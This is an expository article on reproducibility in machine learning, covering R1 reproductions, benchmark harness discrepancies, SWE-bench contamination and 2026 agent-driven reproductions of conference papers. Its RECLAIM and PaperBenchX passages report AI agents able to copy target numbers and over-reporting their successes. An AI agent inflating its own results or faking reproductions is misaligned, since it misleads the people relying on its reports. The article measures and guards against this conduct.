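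DeepSeek made its smaller models by distillation, training them on the outputs of a stronger model without reinforcement learning. Hugging Face collected 350,000 checked answers from R1 and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The recipe is set up for one machine with eight H100s, but Hugging Face doesn't report how many GPU-hours the run took. The table compares the result with DeepSeek's model of the same size. The figures in the middle column appear to come from Hugging Face's own tests, since they differ from the ones DeepSeek published.

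| Test | Open-R1's model | DeepSeek's model, according to Hugging Face | DeepSeek's model, according to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 55.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.6 |

On AIME, Open-R1's model scores above the rerun baseline but below the quoted one. Hugging Face also tested DeepSeek's five other small models, and the AIME scores it measured ranged from 2.2 points above the published figures to 7 points below them. Hugging Face thought the number of answers per question probably explained the differences, because DeepSeek had not specified it. But DeepSeek's updated paper gives 64 answers per question for AIME, the same number Hugging Face used, so something else must have caused the differences. Wrong baseline scores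 have also affected other reinforcement-learning papers.

Distillation is much easier to reproduce than reinforcement learning, and it works better on small models. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model both ways and reached 72.6% on AIME with distillation and 47.0% with reinforcement learning. But distillation requires R1's answers as training data. Open-R1's first step is therefore good evidence that R1's outputs can teach a smaller model to reason, but it provides no evidence about how R1 itself learned.

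### What a $30 copy can confirm

Within days of R1's release, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, reported a much smaller reproduction, *TinyZero*. They applied reinforcement learning to small Qwen models on multiplication and on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions and check them. They trained it on two GPUs and put the cost of seeing this behaviour at under $30.

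The Independent soon said in *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* that the group claimed to have replicated R1. The group had claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero on these two tasks.

DeepSeek had claimed that a model can learn to check its work when the only guidance is a reward for the answer. A second example in a different model, however small, supports this claim because it is only about what can happen. R1-Zero's score of 77.9% on AIME, by contrast, depends on the base model, the training questions, the length limit and the amount of training. TinyZero changed all of these and has no AIME score, and even a score of zero would not have contradicted DeepSeek's result.

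Small-scale reproductions can also fail to show a real effect. TinyZero's model with half a billion parameters did not learn to reason. DeepSeek's own early models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores did not improve. Reinforcement learning worked for DeepSeek only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A group that could afford only the smaller models might have concluded that the method was useless.

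Factors other than size also matter. DeepSeek later applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialized for mathematics, and reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and so could not have been trained on such a model's reasoning. The pretraining data of newer base models may include examples of that reasoning. When one of these models starts to check its work, reinforcement learning may be bringing out behavior the model already had.

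### Predicting large runs from small ones

Far fewer people would need a cluster if the early part of a run could predict the rest. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tested this in work done largely at Meta, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They held back 1,000 mathematics questions from the training set and regularly measured the pass rate, which is the share of the model's answers that were correct. They then fitted this curve:

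*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the compute used so far, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, *B* was 1.70, so the model would have made 76% of its eventual gain at twice *C*_mid and 98% at ten times *C*_mid.

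That run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 0.645. The second half of the run followed the prediction closely. A power law, the type of formula used for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, which would mean that the model eventually answers every question correctly. In three separate runs of a smaller experiment, the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the team treats differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

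These results are good evidence that the first half of a stable run can predict the second half, but much weaker evidence that a small experiment can predict a large one, because most of the tests only doubled the compute. The longest extrapolation, on a larger model, went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. The method also needs a run that stays stable, and the team's initial set-up broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

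Short runs can rank two methods in the wrong order, as early stopping did in architecture search. Models that could write up to 32,000 tokens learned more slowly at first than those limited to 14,000, but ended with a higher pass rate. The same happened with larger batches. Khatri and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the fitted ceilings rather than scores at a small compute budget.

They also found that the averaging method and length penalties mainly changed how fast a model learned, with little effect on its ceiling. Some of the gains in DAPO's table may therefore reflect faster learning, and a longer plain GRPO run might have recovered part of the difference. In contrast, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one early set-up. The change reduced a mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that trained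 the model, which calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. A team could implement the published algorithm correctly and still fall well short of the reported result because of a detail like this.

The curve predicts the pass rate on questions like those in the training set, not benchmark scores. In runs with small batches, benchmark scores stopped improving while the pass rate was still rising. Neither DeepSeek nor the DAPO team could therefore have used a good fit to predict its AIME score.

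Checking these findings takes more hardware than most researchers have. Each standard run used 80 GPUs: 64 generated answers and 16 trained the model. The table shows how long the same work would take on one machine with eight equally fast GPUs, and what it would cost at $2 per GPU-hour. The real price would probably be higher, since $2 was DeepSeek's rate for older chips.

| Experiment | GPU-hours | Time on eight GPUs | Cost |
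|---|---|---|---|
| One early comparison run | 4,000 | 21 days | $8,000 |
| One run to test a single design choice | 16,000 | 83 days | $32,000 |
| The largest run | 100,000 | 1.4 years | $200,000 |
| The whole study | 400,000 | 5.7 years | $800,000 |

A university group could repeat one or two of the early comparisons, but those are too short to test the main prediction. Khatri and colleagues released their curve-fitting code, so anyone with records of a long run can at least check whether the run follows the same curve. Some universities can also do larger experiments. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how best to spend compute on generating answers during reinforcement learning, used a cluster at Carnegie Mellon University for part of its computing.

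## Benchmark scores quoted from other papers

When Hugging Face tested DeepSeek's small reasoning models, one score came out seven points below the figure DeepSeek had published, although both companies ran the same weights. Two careful teams can get quite different scores for one model, even though these should be among the easiest machine-learning results to confirm, since repeating the test often takes only a single GPU. A researcher who copies either team's score into a table of baselines may end up comparing test procedures instead of models.

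### Three MMLU scores for one model

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including US history, computer science and law. In 2023 it was part of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. Users noticed that LLaMA-65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter model, scored much lower there than in Meta's paper. In the forum thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user pointed out that Meta had used custom prompts without disclosing them. Another matched Meta's score by running HELM, Stanford University's evaluation harness.

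Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company then ran eight models through three harnesses: the code from MMLU's creators, HELM, and the EleutherAI harness that the leaderboard used. These are five of the eight:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
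| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by seven or eight points in two harnesses and lost to it by four in the third. No fixed correction would convert one harness's scores into another's, because the EleutherAI harness lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of models that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

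All three harnesses showed the model five solved examples before each question, and the prompts looked almost the same. HELM and the EleutherAI harness both put "Question:" before each question. The EleutherAI harness also added "Choices:" before the options and left out the opening line that named the subject.

The scoring differed more. The original code compares the probabilities the model gives the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable one as the answer, so a model can get the point even if it would have written some other word. HELM takes the model's most likely next token and gives the point only if that token is the right letter.

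The EleutherAI harness calculated the probability of each complete answer, letter and text together, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This can penalize long answers. For example, an answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about 0.001, while one of three tokens at 0.3 each has 0.027, even though each of its tokens is less likely. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reduces the problem, but it is another choice that can change the benchmark score.

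The EleutherAI harness differed from the others in both prompt and scoring, so the table doesn't show the effect of each separately. But HELM and the original code also differed in both, and their scores never differed by more than 2.4 points. The scoring of complete answers is therefore the more likely cause of the 15-point gap.

Hugging Face points out that someone who had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and tested it in the EleutherAI harness would have seen 48.8%, compared it with the published score and concluded that the training had failed. Volunteers soon rewrote the harness's MMLU code to match the original implementation. Readers now need to know the harness's version as well as its name to interpret a score, because the old and new versions give different results.

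Stanford CRFM responded to the wider problem with its own leaderboard, and in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) it announced standardized prompts for every model and the release of all raw prompts and predictions. Hugging Face explains in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that it replaced its leaderboard's tests because models were reaching human scores on MMLU and other tests, and some had probably trained on the test questions or similar material.

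Differences between harnesses, the programs that run a benchmark, sometimes have little effect on scores. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own model tests, compares several harnesses for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Each harness words the question differently, and the default temperature is 0.5 in some and 1.0 in another. Even so, AI developers' reported scores on this test match those from independent runs.

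### Low starting scores in reinforcement-learning papers

After R1, many papers proposed ways to improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. These papers need the model's score before training as a baseline, which anyone can download the model and measure. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers. In most of them, the reported starting score was well below the score from the model's developer or from a standardized rerun. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly.

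One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, had attracted attention by claiming that random rewards worked almost as well as correct ones. On MATH-500, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points and correct ones raised it by 28.8. Another, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), trained a smaller Qwen model on a single problem.

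| | *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards | Wang and colleagues, one example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| Starting score in the paper | About 49% | 36.0% |
| Starting score in a standardized rerun | 64.3% | 51.7% |
| Score after training | About 70% | 73.6% |
| Gain over the paper's starting score | 21.4 points | 37.6 points |
| Gain over the rerun starting score | About 6 points | 21.9 points |

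The audit's main weakness is that the last row mixes two test procedures. A better procedure might also have raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, in which case the original gains would hold. Testing this requires running the models from before and after training in the same harness, which Chandak and colleagues could not do because, as far as they knew, the trained checkpoints had not been released. Their audit is therefore good evidence that the reported gains were unproven, but weaker evidence that they were false.

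Wang's paper gives enough detail to show how a low starting score can arise. Up to about 40% of the untrained model's answers on MATH-500 ended in repeated text, which can prevent the model from giving a final answer. A second language model judged the same responses without regard to format and scored them at 35.8%, almost the same as the harness did, so the harness was not missing correct answers. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the original model for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong, its score rose to 65.0%, so much of the gain came from learning to finish an answer properly.

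Some of this improvement needed no training. When Wang's team put the same single problem, with a worked solution, into the prompt of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, its score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. The model scored 79.2% after reinforcement learning, a gain of 28.2 points over the untrained model without the added example but only 3.8 points over the untrained model with it. Numerical precision also affected scores. Before any training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.0% as downloaded and 39.6% after the training software had saved it in a 32-bit format.

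### What survived a standardized rerun

The rerun scores in the table come from another 2025 audit, which tested published reasoning models under one protocol on rented machines with a single A100 each. The auditors used the same software throughout, with the best sampling settings and a suitable prompt format for each model. They ran the small tests with ten seeds and the larger ones with three. The table gives averages and standard deviations across seeds for some of the models.

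| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1, trained from it | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero, trained from it | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
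| Alibaba's own fine-tuned version | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 82.9 ± 0.1 |

A standard deviation of 4.8 on AIME means the gap between two single runs of the same unchanged model has a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, or two of the 30 problems. Researchers who run each model once could easily report a five-point improvement where none exists. When the auditors tested one model on five computing clusters, its AIME 2024 score varied by up to eight points, even when averaged over several seeds. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points.

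Most of the reported gains from applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled models disappeared when the tests were rerun. The Open-RS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the rerun their model's scores were not significantly different from the starting model's. DeepScaleR was the exception, with clear improvements across the tests.

Reinforcement learning did better on models that had no earlier reasoning training. Oat-Zero's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is about 30 times the larger of the two standard deviations. But its gain on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025, and Alibaba's ordinary fine-tuning reached a higher MATH-500 score. Open Reasoner Zero was the only reinforcement-learning model that consistently beat Alibaba's fine-tuned version of its base model.

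The failure to carry over to newer questions suggests that the older ones were in some models' training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reconstructed the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that most of the surprising reinforcement-learning results came from Qwen2.5 models on well-known mathematics tests. If training on random rewards mainly helps a model recall problems from its training data, a better harness would not reveal this.

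Memorization is still only one possible explanation. Another is that GRPO's clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in computer code, and a third is that any sufficiently strong model can improve this way. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

### The same answers, scored twice

Chandak's team had to compare scores from different runs. Lyu (2026) later avoided this in *Same Answer, New Box* by scoring one set of stored responses in two ways. The study took models from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. Answer extractors are the parts of a harness that find the final answer in a response. The first scoring used extractors copied from public code. The second used a new extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in the text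 or inside the answer box that mathematical prompts usually specify.

In one example, both models correctly chose option B, but the untrained model wrote it in a sentence and the trained one put the letter in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marked the untrained model's answer wrong. On 500 school science questions from the ARC-Challenge test, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with this extractor and 9.8 with the new one. The 20.8-point difference, 68% of the apparent gain, came from where the models wrote their answers.

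With the new extractor, the average gain across three multiple-choice tests and four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so about 82% of the original gain came from a change of format. When independent language models read the responses instead, the share was 77%. For the same responses, the highest and lowest gains from the public extractors differed by a median of 15 points.

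The 82% does not apply to reasoning research as a whole. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests that the extractors' developers had not used them for, so these are not the gains that the models' developers published. A pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe showed almost no format effect. On ordinary mathematics problems, models boxed nearly all the answers they stated, before and after training, and extractors that read only the box worked well.

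### Compute spent on answering

A reasoning model can score higher if it writes a longer chain of reasoning or makes many attempts at each question, so its score depends on both the model and the inference budget (the amount of computation used to answer).

In December 2024, for example, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 with results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles unrelated to ARC-Challenge, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and outside testers got much lower scores.

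| Test | Version of o3 | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning setting | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning setting | 53% |
| FrontierMath | Preview, December 2024 | OpenAI's own test | 25.2% |
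| FrontierMath | Released, April 2025 | Epoch AI's test | About 10% |

The ARC-AGI figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 11.8 points higher with the larger compute budget, which was 172 times the smaller one. The 100 tasks took 33.5 million tokens with the smaller budget and 5.7 billion with the larger. At the prices ARC Prize now uses, that is about $26 and $4,560 per task, while paying a person cost about $5 per task. ARC Prize has revised its prices twice since the first announcement, so a quoted cost needs a date, even when the run is the same. ARC Prize also began to require a measure of efficiency, such as cost, with every reported score.

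ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives several reasons why the released model did worse than the preview. OpenAI had confirmed that the released model was a different one, tuned for chat and other products, and that it could not use as much compute. The preview had also trained on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, while OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. Because these differences all changed at once, we can't tell from the drop from 75.7% to 53% how much each one mattered.

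At its highest reasoning setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Quoting the 82% alone would be misleading, because it represents about 30 correct answers, or 30% if the missing ones count as wrong. The puzzles o3 finished first also tended to be the ones it could solve. ARC Prize left these runs off its leaderboard because of the missing answers and this bias.

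The FrontierMath gap has similar explanations. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reported the lower result from Epoch AI, which created the test. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* cites Epoch's note that the two versions of the test had different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. It also quotes ARC Prize as confirming that every released version of o3 used less compute than the one ARC Prize had tested, and an OpenAI employee as acknowledging that the company had optimized the released model for speed and practical use.

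The December chart showed two bars for o3, one at about 7% and one at 25%, and OpenAI did not explain the upper one. Some readers took the lower bar to be the score from a single attempt. If they were right, Epoch's 10% is consistent with that bar, and the mistake was to treat 25% as o3's ordinary score.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, this became public only when OpenAI announced its score. A reader would want to know about this arrangement before relying on the score, though it does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

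These models are long out of date. Newer OpenAI models already beat o3 on FrontierMath when *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported the discrepancy in April. A paper that still quotes 87.5% as "o3's score" is using the result of a model that the public never had, run at a cost that hardly anyone would pay.

Meta caused similar confusion in 2025 with Llama 4. It submitted one version, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, and released a different version to the public. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* quotes LMArena's reply that Meta should have made this clearer and that LMArena was changing its rules.

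### Coding scores in 2026

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the most prominent test of programming ability. It contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model passes if its fix satisfies the project's tests. The model works through an agent program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands, and a better agent program can raise the same model's score.

AI companies like to list SWE-bench scores when they announce a model. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed a new set of results because the companies had not produced them. The SWE-bench team had run the current models with the same small agent. If a company copies a rival's score from the rival's announcement, its table compares two combinations of model and agent, and needs a label saying so.

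Independent testers also change their methods. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a major upgrade to its agent software in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable. Epoch also runs only the 484 of 500 problems that it could validate on its own machines. Leaving out the other 16 could change a score by up to about three percentage points.

The same month, OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark, which it had helped create in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Models had learned from some of the problems and their solutions during training (contamination), and many of the tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests.

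That is about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that wrote only correct fixes, and had never seen the expected fixes, might therefore score no more than about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so the leading models were close to this limit. A score above it could easily mean that a model had memorized what the tests required. Differences between the leading models had become hard to interpret, even with the same harness and agent.

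OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI later audited that test too, and its *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. A researcher who followed the recommendation and quoted SWE-Bench Pro scores would now have to reconsider those as well.

### What to state with a quoted score

A quoted score should appear with the model version, harness, prompt, number of attempts, inference budget and date. The higher ARC-AGI score for o3 is a useful example because ARC Prize published all six details.

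| Detail | For the score of 87.5% |
|---|---|
| Model version | The o3 preview, which differs from the released o3 |
| Harness | ARC Prize's own test, on its semi-private set of 100 tasks |
| Prompt | Published by ARC Prize with its results |
| Attempts | 1,024 samples per task |
| Inference budget | 5.7 billion tokens in total, or about $4,560 per task at December 2025 prices |
| Date | December 2024 |

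The exact version of a harness's code matters as much as the harness's name. Hugging Face listed the identifier of each version it used for MMLU, so anyone can still run the code that gave LLaMA-65B a score of 48.8%. For a coding test, the agent should be reported along with the harness. If a source leaves out one of the six details, the new paper should state that the detail is unknown, because readers may otherwise assume that the old and new scores were obtained under the same conditions.

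Saved responses are even more useful, because other researchers can use an ordinary computer to apply a different extractor or count missing answers differently, as Lyu did, without running the model again.

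## The mass reproduction of ICML and NeurIPS papers in 2026

Reproducing an experiment usually takes much more work than rescoring saved responses. Edward Raff's successful attempts often took weeks or months. AI agents can now do much of this work for a few dollars, writing code, running it and fixing errors with little supervision. In 2026, three projects used agents to try to reproduce papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The agents worked through thousands of papers in a few weeks but fully reproduced only a small share of them. The most expensive experiments still cost as much to run as before.

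### SAI's review of 168 oral papers

ICML 2026 received 23,918 submissions and chose 168 of them, about 0.7%, for oral presentation. SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168 and published the results in July. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI's system read each paper, downloaded any code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper's claims.

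Only 104 of the papers had public code. SAI completed 105 attempts, so at least one apparently went ahead without it. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight. 程浅 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same two counts but says they come from the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The eight papers are therefore either 7.6% of the 105 attempts or 8.7% of the 92 papers, a small difference. 程浅 also describes the other 58 of the 92 as impossible to reproduce. This is too strong, because SAI may have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in each of those papers, and it never finished some of the experiments.

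SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper, depending on the minimum number of claims a paper needed to be included. The median rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI excluded experiments that its system had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware. Even if a shortage of hardware caused all of these exclusions, it would explain only part of the low scores, because at least half of the remaining claims in a typical paper still failed for other reasons, such as missing files, broken software dependencies or results that did not match.

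SAI also estimated the cost of rerunning each paper in full at Google Cloud's public prices. The last two columns of the table convert these estimates at about $3.30 per H100-hour, the rate implied by Chung and Du's prices, so the converted figures are approximate.

| Paper | Cost of a full rerun | H100-hours | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 105 | $8,900 | 2,700 | 2 weeks |
| Each of the 17 costliest | Over $100,000 | Over 30,000 | Over 5 months |
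| The costliest | Nearly $2.2 million | Nearly 670,000 | 9.5 years |

A typical academic in Khandelwal's survey could use four GPUs for days at a time, but the median rerun would take four weeks on them. Rerunning the 17 most expensive papers would cost more than $3.7 million in total. These costs are for computing alone, so using cheap agents does not reduce them.

SAI's business is checking research, so it benefits from evidence that papers need more checking. Neither Chinese article names the language model its system uses, which makes it hard to judge how much a better agent would improve the scores.

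### The open challenge

Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, ran a more open project from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Anyone could choose an ICML 2026 paper, give it to their own coding agent to reproduce, and publish a logbook of the code, runs and results. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. By comparison, the ML Reproducibility Challenge accepted 16 papers for its NeurIPS track this year.

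At least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. The 51% is not comparable with SAI's scores, because a paper with ten claims counts towards it even if only one is verified.

An automated judge assessed each logbook. A user commenting on a post by ProCreations, who came second, rebuilt the leaderboard from the public records and found that one language model, GLM-5.2, had made every judgement. A claim earned two points if the judge marked it verified or falsified, one if it marked the test as "toy" (reduced in scale or scope), and none if the result was inconclusive. Because verified and falsified claims earned equal points, the scoring gave participants no reason to prefer either outcome.

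Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The user who rebuilt the leaderboard counted 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical claim about a range of values that included the endpoint 2/3. ProCreations tested the endpoint and found the claim failed there. Another participant tested four smaller values, attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence, and got the claim verified. The judge assessed each logbook on its own evidence, so both verdicts followed the rules. Of ProCreations's 267 falsified claims, 142 had a "verified" verdict in someone else's logbook. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence about a paper until someone has compared the experiments behind that verdict with the exact claim.

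The organisers provided very little computing. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 participants to ask would each get $20 in GPU credit, enough for about six H100-hours at $3.30 an hour. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) shows that all 750 places had gone by 17 July, the third day. The credits came to $15,000, less than the cost of two full reruns at SAI's median. Participants could also use their own hardware or pay for more computing, but probably few spent thousands of dollars on one paper.

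Most therefore had to choose small experiments. Under Hugging Face's guide for agents, also titled *Reproducing ICML 2026*, they had to run at least one substantial experiment for each claim where feasible. They could use a toy version only if the real one was unavailable or infeasible, and had to label it and explain why. They could also replace a paper's language model with a similar open one if the model was not the paper's contribution, and this did not count as a toy test. A claim may thus have been marked "verified" using a different model from the paper's. Such a result can support a claim that a method helps, but it cannot confirm the published score.

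Some tests were only loosely connected to the paper being reproduced. One logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested on ten problems whether extra attempts helped a model find answers. Its author chose this test partly because it needed no GPU, model weights or reinforcement learning, and expected two claims to be marked as toy. The test was a very weak proxy because neither outcome would have shown whether the paper's own training method worked.

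The judge may also have failed to label many reduced tests as toy results. The top two participants published 715 logbooks between them, and the judge marked only 46 of their 3,883 claims as toy results. Few people could run full-size experiments for that many logbooks in 19 days. Either most of these claims needed little computing, as mathematical statements and table checks do, or the judge often gave full marks for smaller experiments.

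Small tests can also miss real faults. The challenge confirmed problems that included counterexamples appearing only late in a run, which short experiments had missed. Unlike in the chip-placement dispute, a good result from a reduced rerun is weak support for a claim about long-run behavior, because a short test can look successful just because it ended too soon.

### RECLAIM

The challenge let participants choose their own papers and experiments, so its success rates partly reflect those choices. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the task in advance for each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, specifying a number to reproduce, how close the agent had to get and how many GPU-hours it could use. The number came from the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting models that combine images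 and text, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images.

They divided the papers into three tiers by what the original authors had released. The shares in the third column come from an automated check of 687 NeurIPS papers. Another 10% had either inaccessible materials or no experiments to reproduce.

| Tier | What the agent had to do | Share of NeurIPS papers | Best agent | Papers it reproduced |
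|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run: code, data and weights available | Run or evaluate the released model | 33% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Retrain: no weights | Train the model, then evaluate it | 44% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Reimplement: no code | Write the method from the paper | 13% | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced only 12% of the papers in the Reimplement tier, down from 41%, a larger drop than chance would normally produce. The smaller drop from Run to Retrain could be chance. The tiers also contain different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole gap. For example, authors who release everything may also write clearer papers. A better test would give the same agents some Run papers both with and without their code.

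On the 33 papers in the Retrain tier, stronger agents were much better at building a working experiment than at getting the published number from it. Muse Spark reached at least a partial result on 23 papers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 22, compared with nine for MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest agent overall. But the four agents each fully reproduced between 15% and 27% of the papers.

Each agent had the number it was supposed to reproduce, so it could cheat by copying it. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, checked the logs to trace each reported number to the run that produced it, and gave copied numbers a score of zero. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing the model's scores, and agreed with it on which runs had succeeded with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

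The agents' own reports were much less reliable. They listed 128 successes, while the audit confirmed 73 out of 400 possible runs. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes and had 10 confirmed, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, listing 19 of its 27. Anyone using an agent to rerun a baseline should therefore check the logs as well as the agent's summary.

### Stronger models and other benchmarks

RECLAIM tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the success rates are not evidence of what the best available agents can do. Participants in the ICML challenge chose their own agents, including Claude and Codex, and the overall results are not broken down by agent.

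Other benchmarks give some indication of how much results depend on the task and the model. For PaperBench, Starace and others at OpenAI (2025) had agents rebuild 20 ICML 2024 papers without the original code. With help from the papers' authors, they divided the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks so that an agent could earn partial credit for a paper. In CORE-Bench, an earlier test, agents only have to rerun code that already works. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have almost solved it, which suggests that running working code is no longer the difficult part.

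PaperBenchX, released by the company UniPat AI, did include leading models. 允中 (2026) reports in *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* that the best of ten set-ups, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of 93 papers, or 14%. To prevent agents from copying published numbers, the grading system deletes all their output, disconnects the network and reruns their code. The agents averaged 63% for building the scientific model and 62% for running it, but only 43% for validating the result.

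These papers cover physics, chemistry, materials and other sciences, and the agents had to use specialist simulation software, so the 14% cannot substitute for the missing Claude, GPT and Gemini results on machine-learning papers. The figure does show that a leading model can fail at most full reproductions even when the necessary software is already installed.

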